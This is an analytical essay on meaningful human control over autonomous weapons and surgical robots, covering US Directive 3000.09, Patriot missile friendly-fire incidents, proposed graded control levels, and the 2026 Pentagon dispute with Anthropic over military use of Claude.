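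Using IHL as the minimum standard guarantees some protection for people in the target area, but whether it also guarantees a minimum of human judgement is disputed. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, holds that IHL requires weapons to comply with legal obligations but does not explicitly require human control. If an autonomous weapon passes a legal review, she sees little reason to think that human control is a further duty. On this reading, a weapon could meet the standard with almost no human judgement, as long as it struck lawfully. Moyes, by contrast, reads IHL as requiring a human legal judgement for each attack, which would guarantee some human judgement, although how much is unclear.

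### Judgement spread over the life of a weapon

More recent American writing shifts attention away from the operator. Trabucco imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators to authorise a strike. With one second left, while the operators are still deliberating, it fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks the public is wrong to respond by asking whether the operator had meaningful control, because that question ignores the developers who set the limits of the system's behaviour and the planner who allowed it to strike without approval in remote areas.

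She divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement, and finds human judgement in each. The stages affect one another. An operator who sees a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy may decide differently from one who sees a 5 per cent probability that it is not, so the screen's designer can shape the operator's judgement long before the attack.

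On this view, Article 36's elements look less helpful. Trabucco objects that the law already requires the information, that requiring a positive human action for each attack gives up the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability comes after the attack and does not change how the weapon behaves. The last objection seems hasty, because a commander who expects to answer for a weapon's mistakes has a reason to limit where it operates, which changes what it does.

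Just Security's article on embedded judgement draws practical conclusions from a similar division. Lawyers should work with engineers from the start, because unrepresentative training data can make a weapon misidentify targets, and an operator may see the error too late. Commanders need to know how a system is likely to fail, but not how to write code. Militaries should specify who exercises judgement, when and how, because vague assurances of human control are not enough.

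The approach fits the directive well, since the directive assigns duties to designers, testers, trainers and commanders. It gives a fuller account of where judgement occurs than a theory concerned only with the decision to fire. But it does not say how much judgement is enough. Trabucco denies that the stages add up to meaningful human control, which she calls "a moving target". The Just Security article leaves open what levels of autonomy are appropriate for particular uses. Without a minimum at any stage, a government could answer complaints that the operators had nothing to decide by pointing to careful work by designers.

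### What the formula excludes

An officer who wants to field the tank-hunting aircraft can argue that the commander exercises the appropriate level of judgement by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target. A critic can reply that each strike needs a fresh decision. The formula is consistent with both positions. Senior reviewers must also verify that the weapon allows "appropriate levels" of judgement without being told what those levels are. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, pointed out that the 2023 revision again left the term unexplained. Human Rights Watch called this a missed opportunity.

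The directive's other requirements do exclude unreliable and badly designed weapons. The aircraft would fail them if it strayed outside its area, if trained operators could not understand its interface, or if they had no clear procedure for switching its functions off. The Department of Defense also has an official overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions. But a reliable, well-designed weapon could meet all these requirements while leaving people very little to judge, because the directive sets minimums for the machine's performance but not for the amount of human judgment.

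Defenders of the formula can reply that it does not need its own minimum, because weapons reviews and IHL supply one. The directive requires a legal review whenever the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if there is no senior review. Lawyers must check the weapon against all applicable law, and they could not properly approve one that users could not direct at military targets. Combined with Horowitz and Scharre's second component, this sets a real minimum, because a commander who does not know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful may not launch it.

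The reply answers the charge that the formula permits anything at all, but it still leaves the amount of human judgement to the disputed reading of IHL. Lawyers also review a weapon before anyone uses it, while the formula makes the appropriate level depend on the situation in which someone does, so a single review cannot settle it for every later mission. Reviews also vary in depth. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be plenty for a device that jams small drones but would be very little for a new weapon that selects its own targets in a town, and the directive sets no minimum length for either review.

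According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An army could move from humans initiating actions to humans monitoring them without changing the formula, by deciding that monitoring had become the appropriate level of human judgment.

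### The 2026 order and the dispute with Anthropic

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) bases the order on the rapid development of AI and the need for systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. It noted that the same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

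That instruction followed a dispute with one such company, Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". After months of negotiation failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, which barred its models from the department's systems and defence contract work.

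The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could impose limits beyond those in the law. Because the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, "all lawful uses" could include them. Anthropic wanted a cut-off that the directive does not contain, and it had trained some of its restrictions into the model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a critical system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the statute for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

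A federal judge in San Francisco had ruled the other way in August on a parallel designation under another law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports. The reported rulings concern procurement powers and retaliation, and neither settles how much human judgement a weapon needs. Anthropic's stated objection, that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, does not settle the question either, because a sufficiently reliable model would remove the objection without giving any person more to decide.

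## Human control in weapons already in use

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that armed forces have for decades used weapons that select and engage their own targets. Past incidents can therefore show how much control the person formally in charge actually has.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines human control in air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use to detect, track and intercept aircraft and missiles. It catalogues the automated features of 28 systems and studies four in detail, each of which had shot down an airliner or a friendly military aircraft. Because these four were chosen for their failures, they cannot be used to estimate how often supervision works, but they do show what operators were able to do when something went wrong.

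### From operating to supervising

When an air defence radar detects an object, the software follows it as a "track". The software uses features such as flight path and point of origin to classify the track as an aircraft or a type of missile, and displays it as a symbol on the operator's screen. Operators of older systems did much of this work by hand. As designers automated more of it, operators went from actively controlling the system to watching it.

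Bode and Watts argue that this left operators with a role that is minimal but impossibly complex. Operators have almost nothing to do for hours, so their attention drifts. Then they may have seconds to notice and correct a software mistake. They may also lack a working understanding of how the software classifies tracks, because they no longer classify them themselves.

The word "meaningless" in their title has two senses. Operators' control lacks significance because they cannot deliberate at the speed at which these systems run. Their control has also come to mean less over time, as machines took over one task after another. The first sense suggests that control has fallen below some minimum, while the second describes a decline that someone could observe without setting a minimum.

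In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with a Russian-made Tor-M1 system, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts cite, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get authorisation from superiors but could not reach them. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Iranian officials blamed human error. Bode and Watts argue that this explanation distracts from how the technology had structured the decision.

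### The Tornado shot down over Kuwait

Investigators have published more about the American Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes correspond roughly to levels five and six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

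At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Such missiles home in on radar, so the crew had reason to think they were the target. They sent a signal to check whether the object was friendly and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

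The crew had several possible protections against this mistake, and the British inquiry found a fault in each.

| Protection | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight profile | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Encrypted identification signal | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that its crew could not see |
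| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, leaving only a radio relay through another battery |
| Waiting | The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained crews to engage early |

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, none of which was disobedience by the crew. The crew had complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms. US Central Command also concluded that they had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister,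 told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The ministry does not say which mode the battery was using, but it says the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, so people were formally in charge. The same crew, with the same minute to decide, could have had far more control if they'd had the codes loaded, a data link to headquarters and some practice with false alarms. A description of their formal role would not show that difference, which is a good reason to measure control by degree.

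The crew also needed to know how far to trust the symbol. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile. It would produce about ten false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so a missile symbol would be wrong about half the time even though the software identified almost every aircraft correctly. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, which the board thought suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for the crowded skies of 2003.

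The board nonetheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### An order that fired a missile by accident

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a check before Patriot fired again, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could launch until someone returned them to ready status. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how this precaution failed.

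On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired. The missile's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

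A deliberate human action started this attack, which is one of the things Article 36 asked for in its 2013 paper. But the tactical director had even less control than someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, since that person at least knows what the button does. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging in hindsight. In his view, the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

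*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the causes to Patriot's development. The developers left most feedback from operators until the end, when changing the design was difficult and expensive. Testers had discovered that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. The study argues that even a more experienced crew could have done little, because it would have had so little time and information for overriding the system.

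This supports Trabucco's view that developers and planners exercise much of the judgement in a weapon's use, but it does not show that their judgement can replace the operator's. The people who wrote the classification criteria made decisions about missiles in general without having seen this Tornado, and somebody still had to find out what it was.

### What the person who releases a bomb knows

Diplomats often take a crewed aircraft as the standard of human control. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, observed that people expect a crewed mission to reach the threshold of meaningful control because an operator directly controls the weapon, and she asked whether that is the case.

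A planned airstrike on a building shows why one might doubt that weapons already in use are under meaningful human control. Intelligence staff find out who uses the building. A commander, with legal advice, decides whether it is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. Specialists choose a bomb and a fuse that will destroy the building without bringing down the one next door. The pilot receives coordinates, flies to the right place and releases the bomb. If the bomb steers itself by satellite, the pilot may never see the building and may be unable to check the others' conclusions. The pilot performs the last human action but may know less about the target than anyone else involved.

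Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that any analysis of human control should begin with the targeting process, which links strategic aims to particular attacks. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, also looks to that process to secure human control over autonomous weapons. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that meaningful human control is not the only, or the best, way to describe the human role. She grants that the phrase is intuitively appealing, but says that nobody knows what it means in practice and that an abstract concept is of little use if it ignores how militaries operate.

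Her criticism is persuasive against anyone who considers only the pilot when judging whether a strike is under human control. A rule that required the pilot to understand the target fully would prohibit many carefully planned strikes, and it could allow a careless strike if the pilot had a good view of the target.

It is less clear that the concept itself has to be abandoned. In the planned strike, the pilot's ignorance matters less because other people have examined that building and decided to attack it. In the Patriot case, designers had written criteria, commanders had issued rules and planners had drawn flight routes without accounting for where the Patriot batteries were, but the only people who considered the particular object on the screen had a minute and a misleading symbol to go on. Both cases spread the human role over many people, but someone with enough time and information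 judged the actual target only in the planned strike. "Meaningful human control" is a reasonable name for what the Patriot case lacked.

Militaries have since begun using software in the earlier stages too. According to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), Israeli forces use AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of potential targets before a conflict. American forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to manage and even automate targeting workflows. If the analysts who once examined each building now mostly approve the targets a database suggests, the strike as a whole involves less human judgement, even though the pilot's role is unchanged.

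### Speed, screens and moral judgement

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that adding a human supervisor can solve this problem. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she objects to the assumption that a weapon is a neutral tool that merely carries out its user's decisions. In her view, the system also shapes what the user notices, how they reason and which choices they think they have.

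Schwarz takes her conditions for moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Responsible agents see themselves as responsible, know enough to foresee the likely results of what they do, and decide by a process that is their own, free from undue influence. Speed threatens the last condition. Drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Schwarz distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning from the automatic reasoning people use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, fit fragments of information into a familiar story and overlook missing evidence. The faster and more autonomous the system, the less likely an operator is to reason deliberately.

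Interface design can have a similar effect even without time pressure. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let ground vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. Its software lists "objects of interest", and a person chooses among them. The software therefore selects what to bring to the person's attention before the person makes a choice, though the Army compares it to a second set of eyes. Schwarz stresses that people can act on pity or forgive an enemy, and a list of possible targets does little to prompt such responses.

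The soldier entering a room in Horowitz and Scharre's example has even less time than most of these operators and uses no computer, so speed alone cannot distinguish machine-assisted killing. Schwarz's better point is that the operator uses the available time to look at a conclusion about a person, usually without being able to see how the software reached it, whereas the soldier looks at the person.

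Automation bias is the part of Schwarz's argument that researchers can most easily test. She reports that studies consistently find that people trust computer recommendations uncritically, particularly when time is short, and fail to look for information that contradicts them. Hawley says that over-reliance on automation was a major contributor to the Patriot shootings. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little other information, and an unbiased crew might also have fired. To distinguish bias from a lack of information, an experimenter would have to compare people's decisions on the same evidence with and without a mistaken recommendation, and an accident inquiry has no such comparison.

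Operators also sometimes doubt the machine. A reporter who accompanied Patriot batteries in 2003 told CBS News that operators seeing false targets wondered whether they were "a figment of a computer's imagination". Bode and Watts describe how the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, disregarded instruments that correctly displayed an Iranian airliner's movement and shot the airliner down in 1988. Telling operators to trust the computer less would have helped in the Tornado case but made the Vincennes's mistake more likely. Operators need to know when to trust it, which takes experience with the system's particular faults.

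Schwarz questions whether people can ever have morally adequate control over AI-supported weapons, which is a stronger conclusion than her evidence requires. If speed and opacity weaken judgement by degrees, a slower system with a more informative display should weaken it less. Designers could then improve human control, even if they could never make it adequate by her standard.

### How less control became normal

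When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Designers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, and Hawley and his colleagues had found that the software could not reliably handle ambiguous cases there.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automation and urged caution in conversations with developers, without success. After the 2003 shootings, a technical specialist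 on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

American rules also required "positive human control" over such systems from about the late 1990s. Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term, and officials considered the requirement met even by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He describes control as a continuum from manual operation to full autonomy, and says an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Less training therefore meant less control, but the rule was still satisfied as long as someone sat at the console.

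Bode and Watts think that such changes gradually alter what militaries regard as appropriate. The new standard exists in practice, unannounced, before diplomats have agreed on one, and it may weaken whatever they eventually agree. Bode and Watts infer this norm indirectly, from how states design and operate the weapons. Practice has also moved towards more human control. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017 the Air Force still had to authorise every shot.

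The history of Patriot is nevertheless a good argument for a minimum. Each step that reduced human control had a military reason and looked modest beside the one before. Measuring control throughout could have shown how far it had fallen since 1984, but the Army already had warnings from Hawley, near misses and its own tests. It lacked a point at which it had to stop. The 1984 guidance had set one, at least for automatic mode, but the Army abandoned it when it had a wartime reason to do so. A minimum is unlikely to last if the organisation that finds it inconvenient can also remove it.

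Bode and Watts want international law to set a minimum standard of human control. An operator would have to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions rather than trust them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. They had not learned to recognise false alarms, they lacked a full picture of the airspace, and their training had taught them to trust the system. Bode and Watts call these conditions "hard boundaries", but an operator can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and "sufficient" situational understanding still has to be defined.

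A strict minimum of human control could also get people killed. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement, so a high level of automation is necessary. The Air Force's restriction in 2003 effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile can arrive before anyone can get permission to fire. No more missiles came, so the delay harmed no one. A crew facing such a salvo with no friendly aircraft in the area would have good reason to use the mode that was so dangerous over Kuwait.

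## Rules that vary the required control, for weapons and surgical robots

To permit Patriot's automatic mode in empty airspace but forbid it in crowded skies, a rule has to take the circumstances into account. In 2021, the international law professor Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini proposed a set of such rules. They rank human control on a five-level scale and use facts about the weapon and its surroundings to determine which level the law should require.

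Proponents of varying the required control reject uniform rules as too lax or too strict. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack, but this standard requires no control after launch, however much the situation changes. A ban on all autonomy in selecting and attacking targets would outlaw systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and whose legality has gone largely undisputed. Giving every weapon a human supervisor with a veto would also be inadequate, because faster offensive weapons would leave the supervisor too little time to intervene, and automation bias gets worse when a person can only override what the machine has already decided.

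Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to fill three roles at every level of control. Someone must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, and someone must be answerable under criminal law if the weapon breaks the law. The third role is to ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Unlike the first two, this role applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake.

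### Five levels and three questions

The levels come from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, though Amoroso and Tamburrini altered his fourth and fifth. Human control decreases as the number rises:

- **L1:** A person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses which to attack.
- **L3:** A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
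- **L4:** A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
- **L5:** A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The default here is L1 or L2, and an army may use a weapon with less human control only if states have agreed on an exception for that type of weapon and use. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, did not specify which levels were acceptable.

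Each exception is an if-then rule that sets the required level of control according to what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. The first condition covers whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether people chose its targets in advance, and whether those targets are human beings or objects. The second covers how quickly the surroundings change and whether civilians, friendly forces or enemy autonomous systems are present. The third covers the weapon's sensors and software. An ability to loiter, learn or act in a swarm makes a weapon less predictable, which counts in favour of L1 or L2.

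Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that L3 could be enough for a planned strike, since people have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be enough against combatants on the high seas or in a desert without civilians, where the operator can check whether anyone has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. They would allow L4 only for defence against objects. They rule out L5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that each choice of target can be reliably traced to a person.

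The ICRC's 2021 proposal also varies the requirements. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable, and permit others subject to constraints such as human supervision. The two proposals differ mainly in how they treat weapons they don't specifically mention. The ICRC's would allow them within those constraints, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's would hold them to L1 or L2 until states agreed otherwise.

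### A defensive gun and a loitering munition

Amoroso and Tamburrini give an example of such a rule. If a weapon is exclusively defensive, attacks only objects, and operates in a "sufficiently structured scenario", its operators must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (L4). Suppose an army installs a gun to shoot down mortar shells above an isolated desert base, with no civilian or friendly aircraft nearby. The gun meets these conditions, so a supervisor with a veto is enough. If the crew leaves the console while the gun is running, the army breaks the rule.

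A loitering munition circles over an area while it searches for a target. Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours without anyone intervening after activation. Over a town, it would be an offensive weapon searching for targets of opportunity among civilians. None of the suggested exceptions covers this use, so the default applies. Although a radar is an object, its crew may have moved it next to a school since the launch.

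| | Gun over a desert base | Loitering munition over a town |
|---|---|---|
| What | Defends against shells | Attacks radars as it finds them |
| Where | No civilians or friendly aircraft | Civilians, in a changing scene |
| How | No loitering or learning | Hours of loitering |
| Minimum control required | L4 | L2 |
| Nobody involved after activation | Not enough | Not enough |
| A person supervises with a veto | Enough | Not enough |
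| A person approves each target | Enough | Not enough |
| A person chooses among targets | Enough | Enough |

The scale has five steps, but the rules either allow or exclude each arrangement. They therefore set a threshold, *m*(*s*), that depends on the setting *s*, as described by the facts about what, where and how. UN drafts later expressed a similar idea as "context-appropriate" control. Unlike the American formula, the proposal also sets a nearly fixed limit by excluding L5 in almost every setting.

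It can be hard to tell which level a weapon is at. Some homing missiles can coordinate so that a salvo hits every tank in a line without two missiles choosing the same one. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this attack as L1 because the operator has specified that particular line of tanks, although it looks like L5 because each missile picks its own tank. They call Britain's Brimstone missile a borderline case when it searches a "kill box", an area the operator has marked out, but think the missile, rather than the operator, in effect chooses the target.

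This difference mattered to the Royal Air Force because an earlier Brimstone worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance, so that a person could select the target. The five levels do not avoid Moyes's problem of how large a single attack can be, because whether an operator has chosen a target depends partly on how precisely they have described it.

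### What surgical robots took from the weapons debate

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues had already used the questions about what, where and how to analyse surgical robots, in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019). Amoroso and Tamburrini cite that analysis in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, an earlier version of their proposal written for ICRAC.

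In their paper on surgical robots, Ficuciello and colleagues took the term "meaningful human control" from the weapons debate, along with Article 36's "fire" button example. A surgeon who approves a robot's actions without enough time or information to judge them is in much the same position as the person at the button. They also link control to responsibility. Nobody can blame or punish a robot, so the duty to prevent harm has to fall on surgeons, hospital staff, engineers and manufacturers.

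They applied these ideas to a six-level scale of robot autonomy that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. The table lists the surgeon's duties at the first four levels.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduces the surgeon's hand movements, scaling them down and filtering out tremor | Perform the whole operation |
| 1 | Guides the instruments or resists movement into forbidden areas | Judge the robot's corrections and override them if necessary |
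| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon has selected | Monitor it hands-free and intervene promptly |
| 3 | Generates a strategy for a task | Understand the options, compare them, and choose or approve one |

A level-four robot would perform an entire operation under supervision, and a level-five robot would do so without it. Ficuciello and colleagues set these levels aside as too speculative.

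The rules for weapons set the level of human control according to the setting, while the surgical paper sets the surgeon's duties according to the robot's level of autonomy. The paper also argues that these levels are too coarse. For example, ROBODOC and STAR both carry out level two tasks. ROBODOC mills the thigh bone to make room for a hip implant, and because bone is rigid, engineers can measure it precisely and predict how the surgical site will change. STAR has stitched together the intestine of an anaesthetised pig, and soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow. A surgeon supervising STAR therefore has to be more vigilant and must also judge how well the robot adapts to unexpected movement.

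A similar difference arises at level one, where the surgeon needs to check a robot more often if it has learned for itself which areas to avoid than if the surgeon had marked them out. Ficuciello and colleagues conclude that "one size" of control does not fit every robot at the same level. They do not say how many checks are enough, or how well a surgeon must understand a strategy before approving it. The duties they set for surgeons can be more or less demanding, but the requirement of "sufficient" time and information still implies a minimum.

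### When the machine is meant to help

Unlike a weapon's target, a surgical patient usually consents to the procedure and hopes to benefit from it. Ficuciello and colleagues therefore have to balance human control against beneficence, the medical duty to promote the patient's wellbeing. They report that the robot STAR outperformed expert surgeons on several measures when stitching pig intestine. They also cite a comparison of 78 hip replacements in which no patient in the robotic group had a thigh bone fracture during surgery. If a robot performs a task better than a surgeon, the surgeon could harm the patient by intervening unnecessarily.

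The conflict is sharpest in an emergency. When an aneurysm bleeds, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could review its plan. The robot could start by default and leave the surgeon a brief chance to stop it or, more drastically, perform a limited task that the surgeon could not block. Ficuciello and colleagues call this second arrangement "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place it between levels three and four. They raise it as a possibility, since no robot had it when they wrote. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) returns to the conflict and again discusses emergencies.

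So Tamburrini co-wrote both a proposal that almost entirely excludes L5 for weapons and a paper that considers something similar to L5 for a small surgical task. The positions are consistent if the main objection to L5 is that a machine should not decide whom to harm. A patient can also agree to the robot's role in advance, and Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that informed consent may have to cover the surgeon's power to override the robot. But defensive weapons differ less clearly from surgery. If the crew of the desert gun had to approve every shot, incoming shells might kill people on the base, so the L4 exception also gives up some human control to protect people.

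Requiring human control can also restrict who benefits from surgical robots. Only a few highly trained surgeons can stitch tiny blood vessels together, and automation might let less experienced surgeons offer the operation. But if judging the robot's work takes as much expertise as doing it by hand, requiring meaningful control would still limit the operation to those few specialists. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether special training in supervision could solve this problem.

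### Surgical autonomy in 2025 and 2026

Most robots in operating theatres still do very little by themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86 per cent of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at level one and 6 per cent at level three. With the da Vinci system, which dominates thoracic surgery, the surgeon controls every movement from a console.

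Experimental systems do more. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns surgery by imitation. According to Electronics360, it learned gallbladder surgery from captioned videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, then performed it with 100 per cent accuracy, more slowly than a human surgeon but with comparable results. The paper's abstract refers more modestly to performing "surgical steps". In September 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* reported that a robot had completed an appendix removal in three of four live rabbits. The paper does not claim full autonomy, because a surgeon selected each phase of the operation.

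Autonomy levels from different studies are not always comparable. Ficuciello and colleagues place the da Vinci at level zero, but *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* counts remote operation and tremor filtering as level one. Ficuciello and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level two, while *Surgery 4.0* puts it at level four, emphasising that the robot itself removes the bone once the surgeon has approved the plan. According to *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, autonomy is increasingly assessed task by task, so one operation can involve several levels. These differences matter little in a survey, but if a surgeon's legal duties depended on the level, a manufacturer could change those duties by picking a different classification.

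### Who classifies the setting

For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on the exceptions together. A state that wanted an exception would have to notify the others and give its legal and ethical reasons. They don't want to leave these decisions to national weapons reviews, because criteria can differ between states and a state can relax its own over time. Their 2019 version also mentions a proposal that states keep records of each engagement, which a treaty body could request if it had evidence of illegal autonomous operation.

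These arrangements determine who writes the rules, but someone on the attacking side must still decide in each battle whether the setting is "sufficiently structured". Amoroso and Tamburrini give the high seas and deserts as examples but do not define the term precisely. Some of the vagueness has therefore moved from "meaningful" to "structured". This is still an improvement, because investigators can often find out whether civilians were present but would struggle to establish whether an operator's control was meaningful.

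Deciding whether a weapon meets the first condition of the L4 rule, that it attack only objects, partly means predicting whether its software will recognise them correctly. In the Patriot shootings, the software classified an aircraft with two people on board as a missile. Patriot nominally met the condition because it was defending against missiles. A commander who also judged the airspace structured, perhaps because planners had assigned routes to friendly aircraft, could have concluded that a veto was enough.

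The setting can also change after someone has classified it. Suppose an L3 exception allows a weapon to attack a military convoy on an empty desert road, and the convoy then drives into a town. The minimum rises to L2, so an operator who has only been approving the program's choices must start selecting the targets or call off the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini chose a strict default partly because conditions can change quickly, but their rules don't include a procedure for changing levels during an attack.

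*The robotic PIANO* recommends that every automated function in surgery have a stated operating domain, handover plan, override rights and accountable supervisor, among other things. The same requirement would help with the convoy, where it would mean specifying in advance where the L3 permission ends, who takes over at that point, and what the weapon does if nobody responds.

Software could also classify the setting, but then a machine would partly determine how much human control it needs. In the rabbit experiments, a program was supposed to recognise the phase of the operation from the camera image. It failed with the endoscope that the team used for the live operations, so the surgeon selected the phase instead. The surgeon was there and could see that the program was failing. If a weapon's software mistook a town for open country and lowered the required level of human control, nobody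 might be watching closely enough to notice.

### Whether the levels measure supervision

A higher rank on the scale does not guarantee more control. The operator who approved each target was at L3 whether they had ten minutes, one minute or ten seconds, and in a town even the ten-minute arrangement would fail the default requirement. If the software instead showed the operator two targets and allowed ten seconds to choose between them, the arrangement would count as L2 and meet the requirement, although the operator could find out far less about either target than in ten minutes.

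Besides the levels, Amoroso and Tamburrini require training that counters automation bias, displays that people can interpret, and explanations of why a system proposes or takes an action. In the 2019 version, a weapon that fails the display and explanation requirements is incompatible with MHC. The operator with ten seconds would probably fail on these grounds. But these requirements have no cut-offs comparable to the five levels, so the most precise part of the proposal measures little of what the operator understands.

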